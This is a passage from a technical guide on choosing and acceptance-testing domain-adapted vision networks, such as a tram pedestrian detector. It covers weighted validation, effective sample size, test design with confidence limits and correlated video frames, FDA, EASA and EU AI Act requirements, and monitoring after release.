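| Candidate A | 2% | 30% | 4.8% | 16.0% |
| Candidate B | 5% | 10% | 5.5% | 7.5% |

Ordinary validation chooses A, while weighted validation correctly chooses B.

Real images don't come in two kinds with known frequencies, so the team has to estimate the weights. It can train a small classifier to distinguish source from target images. With $n_S$ source and $n_T$ target images, Bayes' rule gives

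$$w(x) = \frac{n_S}{n_T}\cdot\frac{P(\text{target}\mid x)}{P(\text{source}\mid x)}$$

With equal numbers of source and target images, a source image gets a weight of 4 if the classifier assigns it an 80% probability of coming from the target. The weight rises to 99 at 99% and 999 at 99.9%, so an error of less than one percentage point in the classifier's probability can change a weight tenfold.

### When two images decide the result

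Large weights can make the estimate unreliable even if they are exactly right. Suppose half the target images show snow, but only 2 of the 1,000 source validation images do. Each snow image then has a weight of 250, and each of the rest has a weight of 0.5. Candidates C and D are both wrong on 5% of ordinary images. On snow images, C is wrong 10% of the time and D 40%, so their true target errors are 7.5% and 22.5%.

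Every mistake on a snow image adds 250/1,000, or 25 percentage points, to the estimated error, so the estimate for either candidate will be about 2.5%, 27.5% or 52.5%. If the two make their mistakes independently, there is a 7% chance that D makes fewer snow mistakes than C and a 38% chance that they tie. In a tie, the choice depends on the ordinary images, on which neither candidate is better. Overall, the team picks the wrong candidate about a quarter of the time.

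The effective sample size gives a warning:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Here the effective sample size is about 8, so the 1,000 images provide roughly as much information as 8 equally weighted ones. Lawal and colleagues used such weights to compute prediction intervals, with a method that returns no interval when the weighted data cannot support one. On overlapping targets, it returned no interval for 54% of cases on a dataset with an effective sample size of 12, but for at most 1% on datasets with an effective sample size above 120. Using exact weights did not help, as the method returned no interval for 28% of cases with exact weights and 26% with estimated ones.

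One remedy is to raise every weight to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of 0.5, the snow images' weight falls from 250 to 16, and the effective sample size rises from 8 to about 545. But snow then makes up only 4% of the total weight instead of 50%, so the estimate mostly describes the old conditions again. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) points out that the best power depends on unknown features of the problem, such as the severity of the shift and the noise. Weighted validation is a common way to choose the power, but it has the same problem with large weights.

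You and colleagues' method, deep embedded validation, reduces the variance in two ways. First, it computes the weights from the candidate network's own features instead of from the images or a general network's features. Adaptation often makes source and target features more alike, which makes the weights less extreme. Second, it uses the fact that the true weights average 1:

$$\hat R = \overline{wL} + \eta\,(\overline{w} - 1), \qquad \eta = -\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(wL,\,w)}{\mathrm{Var}(w)}$$

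The bars denote averages over the validation images. An average weight of 1.25 means that heavily weighted images are overrepresented. With that average weight, a weighted loss of 0.30 and $\eta$ = −0.2, the corrected estimate is 0.25. If $wL$ and $w$ have a correlation of 0.9, the correction removes 81% of the variance.

Kaichao You and colleagues tested model selection on VisDA, where a network learns from computer-drawn objects and has to recognize real ones. They tuned one adaptation method over 25 combinations of settings.

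| Rule for choosing the settings | Target accuracy |
|---|---|
| Source error | 66.4% |
| Weights from a general network's features | 54.7% |
| Weights from each candidate's features | 70.2% |
| The same, with the correction | 72.4% |
| Target labels | 72.6% |

Weights based on general features led to choosing a model almost 12 points worse than the one chosen without weights. The full method did almost as well as choosing with target labels, but it assumes that the same features have the same label in source and target. If a network maps snow-covered bushes onto the features of pedestrians, the two distributions may look perfectly aligned, and the weights won't reveal the error.

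*Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) trains a network, under constraints, to estimate the density ratios used as weights. It also controls the average squared weight, which limits the variance of the weighted loss. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) covers ratios with no upper limit, whereas much of the earlier theory assumed a limit or an exactly known ratio. Neither approach can make up for the snow images missing from the validation data.

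Later comparisons have been less favourable to weighting than the VisDA result. In *SIMSHIFT*, Setinek, Galletti and colleagues (2026) used 1,508 training runs to adapt networks that replace engineering simulations. They listed the best combination of adaptation method and selection rule for 13 pairs of network and dataset. The best combination used plain source validation in six cases, simple weighting in four and deep embedded validation in three. No rule was consistently best, and selection with target labels still gave better results.

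### A procedure with unlabelled target data

The team should first compute the effective sample size. If it is in the hundreds and the labelling rules have not changed, weighted validation is worth comparing with the ordinary ranking. If it is near ten, the weighted ranking is mostly noise, and the team should keep the ordinary ranking or label some target images. The team can also rank candidates by the accuracy estimates from confidence and agreement described earlier. Yu and colleagues traced many of these estimates' failures to shortcuts. The estimates ranked networks reasonably well when the groups in the data did not involve a misleading correlation.

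If only the class frequencies have changed, there is a simpler way to choose. Volpi, Moreo and Sebastiani (2025), in *Transductive Model Selection under Prior Probability Shift*, note that a two-class classifier's recognition rates for each class then stay the same, while its accuracy changes:

$$\text{accuracy} = q\cdot\text{TPR} + (1-q)\cdot\text{TNR}$$

Here $q$ is the share of examples in the positive class, and TPR and TNR are the shares of positive and negative examples that the classifier gets right. Suppose one candidate recognizes 60% of cyclists and 98% of other road users, and another recognizes 90% of each. When 10% of road users are cyclists, the first is more accurate, at 94.2% against 90%, but when half are cyclists, its accuracy falls to 79% while the second's stays at 90%. Volpi and colleagues propose keeping all the trained candidates, estimating their accuracy on each new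 batch of unlabelled data, and using the one with the highest estimate. A camera owner could repeat this whenever the traffic changes, without further training.

### Spending a few target labels

A team with 100 labelled target images could use them to choose a candidate model or to train one. You et al. argue that adapting the network with target labels often gives better results than using them only for selection. The German-trained car detector supports this view. Fine-tuning it on ten labelled scenes recovered most of the performance it had lost on Waymo's data. Choosing among source-trained copies is unlikely to recover as much. In experiments by Kumar et al., using target labels to decide when to stop fine-tuning added only two points.

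There is also evidence for using labelled target images to choose between models. On VisDA, choosing by target labels instead of source error added six points without any training on those labels, though this used labels for the whole target set. On Camelyon17, candidates with the same source accuracy differed by up to 45 points in target accuracy, so even a small labelled target sample would identify the worst. Without held-out target images, the team would also not notice if fine-tuning had made the network worse.

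As in the earlier example of two checkpoints, 100 labelled images are often too few to separate candidates two points apart, but they can reveal larger differences. If two candidates differ in accuracy by six points, and on 20% of images exactly one is right, the worse candidate scores higher only about 7% of the time. With very few labels, selection can fail completely, as it did when Harvey and colleagues tried to tune a penalty with one image per class.

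No experiment seems to have compared training on a small set of target labels with using the same labels to select a model, across a range of set sizes. The evidence suggests training on most of the labels when the starting network does badly on the target and fine-tuning could clearly help. More of the labels should go to selection when good candidates already exist and their source scores are close. In either case, the team should compare only a handful of candidates, since each additional one adds another chance of a lucky score. Source scores can be used to make the shortlist, but it should include one or two candidates of a different kind, such as an earlier checkpoint or a lightly tuned network, in case the source ranking is reversed on the target.

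Cross-validation lets the team use the same labels for both fine-tuning and choosing a recipe. The team divides its 100 images into five groups, keeping images from the same drive together. For each candidate recipe, it fine-tunes on four groups and tests on the fifth, repeating this until it has tested on every group. It then trains the best recipe on all 100 images, for about as many steps as worked best in the five runs. With four recipes, this takes 21 short training runs. The winning score is slightly too high because the team chose the best of four, and it describes the recipe rather than the final network, which still needs testing on separate target images.

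## Setting and running the acceptance test

The acceptance test is the last check before an adapted network goes into service. Before running it, the team chooses the metric, the required value, the test data and the decision rule. The test uses only data that nobody has used to train the network or to choose between candidates.

### The metric

The right metric depends on the harm an error does. Suppose a tram has a camera that warns the driver of people on the track. If the system misses someone, that person may die. False alarms make the driver brake unnecessarily and, if frequent, ignore later warnings. A suitable metric is recall on people at a fixed operating point, the confidence cut-off the tram will use, set to keep false alarms tolerable. Mean average precision (mAP) is less suitable because it gives parked cars the same weight as people and averages over cut-offs the tram will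 never use.

It also matters whether the test counts frames or events. At ten frames a second, false alarms in only 0.1% of frames add up to 36 an hour. Recall per frame can be misleading too. If a person is in view for five seconds, a detector that misses every fifth frame and one that misses the first ten frames both have a recall of 80%. The first warns the driver almost at once, but the second warns a second late, and a tram at 40 km/h covers 11 metres in that time. A better measure is the share of people detected before the tram comes within braking distance.

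Detectors with nearly the same mAP can make different kinds of error. Finkbeiner and colleagues counted the errors of their bicycle detectors, using detections with a confidence of at least 0.3 and accepting those whose centre was within 2 metres of the true one. After fine-tuning, TransFusion-L and VoxelNeXt differed by only 0.1 points of mAP. On pedestrians, TransFusion-L's type of detector raised few false alarms, while VoxelNeXt's type raised more but had higher recall. Using the same cut-off for every detector may explain part of this difference. The researchers consider recall more important for pedestrians and cyclists, because a missed detection is more dangerous than a false alarm.

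For a self-driving car, the metric can also measure how errors would change the car's driving. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, train a planner that outputs a probability distribution over the car's position $x_t$ at each future moment. They run it once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, and add up the differences between the two distributions:

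$$\text{PKL} = \sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(x_t \mid \text{true objects})\,\big\|\,p(x_t \mid \text{detected objects})\big)$$

Missing a pedestrian in front of the car changes the plan far more than missing a parked car far behind it. But the score depends on the planner, so if the planner barely responds to cyclists, missing them hardly affects the score. The score also has no natural unit, which makes it hard to choose a required value, so it works better as an addition to recall than as a replacement.

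### The required value

The required recall should come from the risk that remains with the whole system in use. Suppose drivers on the tram line have to brake for someone 2,000 times a year and overlook 1% of these people. A camera with 95% recall would miss one of those 20 people, and one with 90% recall would miss two. This assumes that the camera's errors are unrelated to the drivers', but fog and darkness hide people from both, so recall in those conditions needs its own requirement.

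The team has to set the required score before the test, because afterwards it is easy to find reasons to accept a lower one, such as 93%. It should also write down the details that can change the score by several points, such as the confidence cut-off, the overlap a box needs to count as correct, and how to score people who are mostly hidden.

### The number of test cases

A measured accuracy of $\hat p$ on $n$ independent cases has a standard error of

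$$\sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

A measured rate of 95% on 400 images has a standard error of 1.1 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval extends about 2 points in each direction. Halving that margin takes 1,600 images.

If the measured score only had to exceed the requirement, half of all networks whose true accuracy is exactly at the requirement would pass by luck. A stricter rule requires the lower confidence limit, 1.645 standard errors below the score, to exceed the requirement. If the requirement is 95%, a score of 96% on 400 images fails because its lower limit is 94.4%, but the same score on about 1,040 images passes.

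For rare errors, the team can put an upper limit on the miss rate by counting cases without a miss. If the true miss rate is $q$, the chance of no misses in $n$ independent cases is $(1-q)^n$, which falls to 5% at $q \approx 3/n$. So 300 cases without a miss show, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below about 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without a miss. If the team allows one miss, it needs about 475 cases to show a rate below 1%.

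A small test can also reject a good network. A network with a true miss rate of 0.5% meets the 1% requirement, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 300 cases without a miss. Before collecting the data, the team should therefore calculate the chance that a network with the miss rate it hopes to achieve would pass.

### Frames from the same recording

These formulas assume independent cases, and neighbouring video frames are not independent. If a detector misses a person in one frame, it will probably miss the same person in the next. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the score on a single frame, and $\rho$ the correlation between the scores of two frames from the same recording. The sum over a recording of $m$ frames then has the variance

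$$m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2 = m\sigma^2\,\big[1 + (m-1)\rho\big]$$

Independent frames would give only $m\sigma^2$, so the factor in brackets, called the design effect, is how much the correlation inflates the variance. Dividing the number of frames by the design effect gives the effective sample size. The table shows three ways of collecting 400 frames, with an accuracy of 95% and $\rho = 0.3$.

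| Recordings × frames | Design effect | Effective sample size | Margin of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 × 1 | 1 | 400 | 2.1 points |
| 100 × 4 | 1.9 | 211 | 2.9 points |
| 20 × 20 | 6.7 | 60 | 5.5 points |

Finkbeiner and colleagues' three test recordings have about 29 frames each. With $\rho = 0.3$, the effective sample size is about 9, and with $\rho = 1$ it is 3. Three recordings are too few to estimate $\rho$, so it is safest to count them as three cases. Even three may be too many, because the researchers cut longer rides into 15-second sequences, and two sequences from the same ride share the same weather and light.

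A team with a few dozen recordings or more can get an interval without knowing $\rho$. It draws whole recordings at random, with replacement, until it has as many as the original set, and computes the metric on them. It repeats this a thousand times and uses the middle 95% of the results as the interval. This also works for mAP, which has no simple formula for its standard error.

For tests without a miss, the unit is the encounter. Three hundred frames of one pedestrian provide a single case.

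### Results by class and condition

The score for a rare condition can be very uncertain. If 5% of 400 test images are night scenes, an accuracy of 90% on those 20 images has a standard error of 6.7 percentage points. The team needs to collect enough cases of each class and condition in which a failure would matter, even if those cases are then more common in the test set than in deployment.

Not every combination of operating conditions can have its own sample. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) suggests testing performance over all pairs of conditions. With four kinds of weather, three of lighting and three of road, there are 36 combinations, but 12 well-chosen ones contain every pair. Such a test would include rain at night and rain on a highway, but perhaps not rain on a highway at night, so it could miss a fault that appears only when all three occur together.

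Requiring a pass in every group makes the test stricter. A network with a 90% chance of passing each of ten independent group tests has only a 35% chance of passing them all. The team can collect more data per group, or require a pass for release only in the most dangerous groups and report the results for the rest.

### Comparison with the old network

Running the old and the new network on the same test cases shows which errors are new. If the old network finds 900 of 1,000 people and the new one finds 920, the gain of 20 could consist of 70 people newly found and 50 newly missed. The 50 new misses are worth examining individually, because they may have something in common, such as wheelchairs, and because drivers who have learned where the old system fails won't expect them. The counts also give the standard error of the gain, about $\sqrt{70+50} \approx 11$ people, so the gain is only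 1.8 standard errors above zero.

When an update is meant to reduce false alarms without losing recall, the team sets a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss of recall it will accept. Suppose that, among 1,000 people, the new network misses 30 whom the old one found and finds 25 whom the old one missed. Recall falls by 0.5 points. The lower confidence limit is a fall of 1.7 points, which is within a margin of 2 points.

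Small permitted losses can add up over several updates. If each of five updates lowers recall by one point, the final network is five points worse than the original, even though each version passed its comparison with the one before. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, therefore recommends comparing an updated device with both the original version and the most recent previous one.

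If the old conditions will return in deployment, the test needs a sample from them as well, with its own required value.

### Objects outside the label set

The test also needs to include objects that have no label in the new task, such as a fallen branch or a mattress on the track. It should measure coverage, the share of these objects that get at least one box, because in-domain accuracy is not a substitute for it. Bui and colleagues fine-tuned a detector five times, changing only the random seed. Coverage varied by 2.25 points between the copies, and the one with the highest in-domain accuracy had the lowest coverage.

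The team can set a limit, such as five points, on how much coverage the network may lose on a public dataset. The most dangerous objects should also appear in the team's own recordings.

### Running the test once

Each use of a test set makes its next result less reliable. With the rule above, a network exactly at the required value has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the team tests five such versions, each on fresh data, the chance that at least one passes is 23%. On a single test set, the versions share many errors, which lowers this chance, but the chance rises if the team uses those errors to guide its changes. Suppose seven of the people the network missed were carrying umbrellas, and the team adds images of people with umbrellas to the training data. The new version detects these seven, but people on scooters, who happened not to be in the test set, remain as hard to detect as before.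 The score therefore improves more than performance in deployment does.

Reusing a test set does not always do serious damage. Researchers compared their classifiers on the same ImageNet images for years, yet the ranking stayed much the same on Recht and colleagues' new test set. However, the reused set had 50,000 images, and the classifiers often differed by several percentage points. A 400-image test set used to decide between 94% and 95% is much easier to spoil through reuse.

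As a safeguard, someone outside the team can keep the test data, record each use, and report only whether each requirement was met. If the team expects to need up to five attempts, requiring 99% confidence in each keeps the overall chance of passing by luck at or below 5%. Once the team has studied individual errors on the test images, it can move those images into the training or validation data, but it needs new ones for the next test.

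The test labels need similar care, because if 3% of them are wrong, a perfect network scores 97%. The people who label the test set should not see any candidate's predictions, because seeing them could bias the labels in that candidate's favour.

The test also has to use the network in the form that will be deployed. Engineers often convert a trained network to lower numerical precision so that it fits on a small processor, and this can change its outputs. EASA expects developers to measure the final performance on the test data after all such conversions, and to pass the result to the safety assessment of the whole system.

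### Three candidates for the tram

Suppose the tram's team has three candidates. A is an early checkpoint of a fine-tuning run, B is a late checkpoint of the same run, and C is a mixture of three-quarters B's weights and one-quarter the old weights. The team has used validation data to set each candidate's confidence cut-off so that the candidate raises at most one false alarm an hour.

The team decides in advance to test all three candidates and, of those that meet every requirement, to release the one with the highest recall at night. Testing three candidates gives three chances of a lucky pass, so the team allows each a 1.7% chance instead of 5%. The lower limit is then 2.13 standard errors below the measured recall. The test contains 1,500 people by day and 600 at night, each from a different recording. The table gives the measured recall, with the lower limit in brackets.

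| | A | B | C | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.47 | none |
| Validation mAP | 61.2 | 65.0 | 63.4 | none |
| Recall by day | 95.2% (94.0%) | 97.4% (96.5%) | 96.6% (95.6%) | lower limit above 95% |
| Recall at night | 93.5% (91.4%) | 88.0% (85.2%) | 93.2% (91.0%) | lower limit above 90% |
| People newly missed | 12 | 38 | 15 | at most 21 |
| Loss of coverage | 3 points | 11 points | 4 points | at most 5 points |

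The lowest validation loss would select A, and the highest mAP would select B, but only C meets all the requirements.

A has the lowest loss because it is less overconfident than B, but being less overconfident does not help it find people. Its daytime recall is above 95%, but the margin is too small to rule out luck. With more test data, A might turn out to be good enough.

The case for rejecting B is clearer. Its mAP is raised by tighter boxes and by the many daytime images in the validation set, on which B is the best of the three. But at night its measured recall is already below the requirement, and it no longer detects many objects outside the label set. More test data would probably confirm the rejection.

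If all three had failed, the team would have had to go back to training and then test the result on new recordings. It could not have lowered the requirement to accept the least bad of the three.

### What official documents ask for

In the United States, manufacturers normally need new FDA authorization before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets them make changes described in advance without a new authorization. The current recommendations are in the FDA guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which replaced a December 2024 version.

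In the December 2024 version, the FDA recommends that manufacturers state in the plan how they will collect data, retrain, test and release each change, with acceptance criteria and statistical tests fixed beforehand. It also recommends that they keep the test data away from the developers and, if they plan to reuse it, explain how they will prevent the developers from learning too much about it. If a change does not meet the criteria, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release the change. The manufacturer may repeat the test only if the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), the August 2025 version requires a new submission for a change that cannot meet the plan's criteria.

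Under the 2024 definitions, which Innolitics' *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024) reproduces, test data should also generally come from several sites that supplied no training or tuning data. ("Tuning data" is the FDA's term for what engineers call validation data.) This guidance suits a device sold to many hospitals, but not a camera that will only ever watch one junction.

The FDA's hypothetical examples show which changes a plan covers. In one, a manufacturer plans to make its software for analysing photographs of skin lesions available on more smartphones. It may add phones whose cameras meet the plan's minimum specifications if the software passes the planned tests. Adding a heat-sensing camera requires a new submission because the plan did not include one. In another example, a manufacturer retrains ventilator software as planned but has to determine the correct answers by a different method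 from the one in the plan, so this also requires a new submission.

Under the transfer learning section of EASA's Concept Paper (Issue 02, March 2024), developers assess whether a trained network's intended behaviour, operating conditions, performance and documentation suit the new application before reusing it. They also identify and deactivate any functions the new application doesn't need. Almost every objective for a newly trained network then applies, including data collection, training, robustness tests and checks on the final hardware. Reusing a network therefore saves data and training time, but developers still have to do most of the work of proving it safe.

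Developers who move an approved function to another airport get somewhat more credit. They can keep much of the original design and training plan, but still have to collect and label data for the new airport and repeat most of the verification.

The Concept Paper is non-binding preparatory guidance. A proposed Issue 03, open for comment until August 12, 2026, would extend it to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation (EASA, 2026). In November 2025, EASA also published proposed specifications, NPA 2025-07, which it describes as a response to the high-risk requirements of the EU's AI Act.

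For road vehicles, the closest equivalent is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, published in December 2024. It supplements ISO 26262, which covers faults in electronics and software, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise even when nothing is broken, such as a detector failing to recognize a person. Developers derive the AI component's safety requirements from those of the vehicle and support them with evidence from data management, testing and monitoring in operation.

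Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must test them before release, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined beforehand. The data they use must reflect the geographical and functional setting in which the system will operate, and the instructions for use must state the system's accuracy. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. For systems that continue to learn in use, changes that the provider specified in the first assessment do not count as substantial. The FDA takes a similar approach.

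These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, as *The National Law Review* reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026). The earlier date applies to uses listed in the Act itself, such as safety components in road-traffic management, and the later one to AI in products already subject to EU safety legislation. Cars and aircraft fall under their own sectoral rules, which are to take the Act's requirements into account.

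None of these documents gives a general pass mark. The FDA's examples use a letter as a placeholder for the required sensitivity and note that a real plan should contain specific criteria. The developer still has to choose the number and justify it.

### Monitoring after release

A pass applies only to the conditions at the time the test recordings were made. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, suggests asking applicants how they will detect falling performance, data drift and unexpected behaviour after deployment.

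The team needs to label a random sample of frames, including frames in which the network detected nothing. User reports are not enough, because a missed person usually leaves no trace in the system's records. Suppose a classifier was 95% accurate in the acceptance test, and the team labels 200 independent images a month and raises an alarm if accuracy on them falls below 92%. If the classifier's accuracy is still 95%, a false alarm will occur about once in 40 months. If it has fallen to 90%, the team has about an 80% chance of noticing within a month. A fall to 93% could go unnoticed for much longer.

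Unlabelled data can give an earlier warning. A sudden change in image brightness or in the share of each predicted class is a reason to label more images immediately.

The team should measure the network's performance again after a new camera is installed, a software update alters the camera's images, the site or season changes, the labelling rules change, or a serious incident occurs, even if no alarm has gone off. If performance has dropped, the team should look for the cause before retraining. For example, if the lens is dirty, the team should clean it, because a network retrained on images from a dirty lens may do worse once the lens is clean.

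The FDA also asks manufacturers whether they have criteria for returning to an earlier version. Reverting is quick if the team has kept the old weights, their confidence cut-off and their normalization statistics. It helps if an update caused the problem, but if the conditions have changed, the earlier version may be no better. The system may then have to operate with tighter limits, such as a lower speed at night, until a new network passes the acceptance test.

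The team can use images from deployment for both training and monitoring, but has to keep the two uses separate. Frames saved because the network failed on them are useful for training but not for measuring accuracy. The monthly random sample gives a fair estimate of accuracy only if the team tests the network on it before training on any of it.
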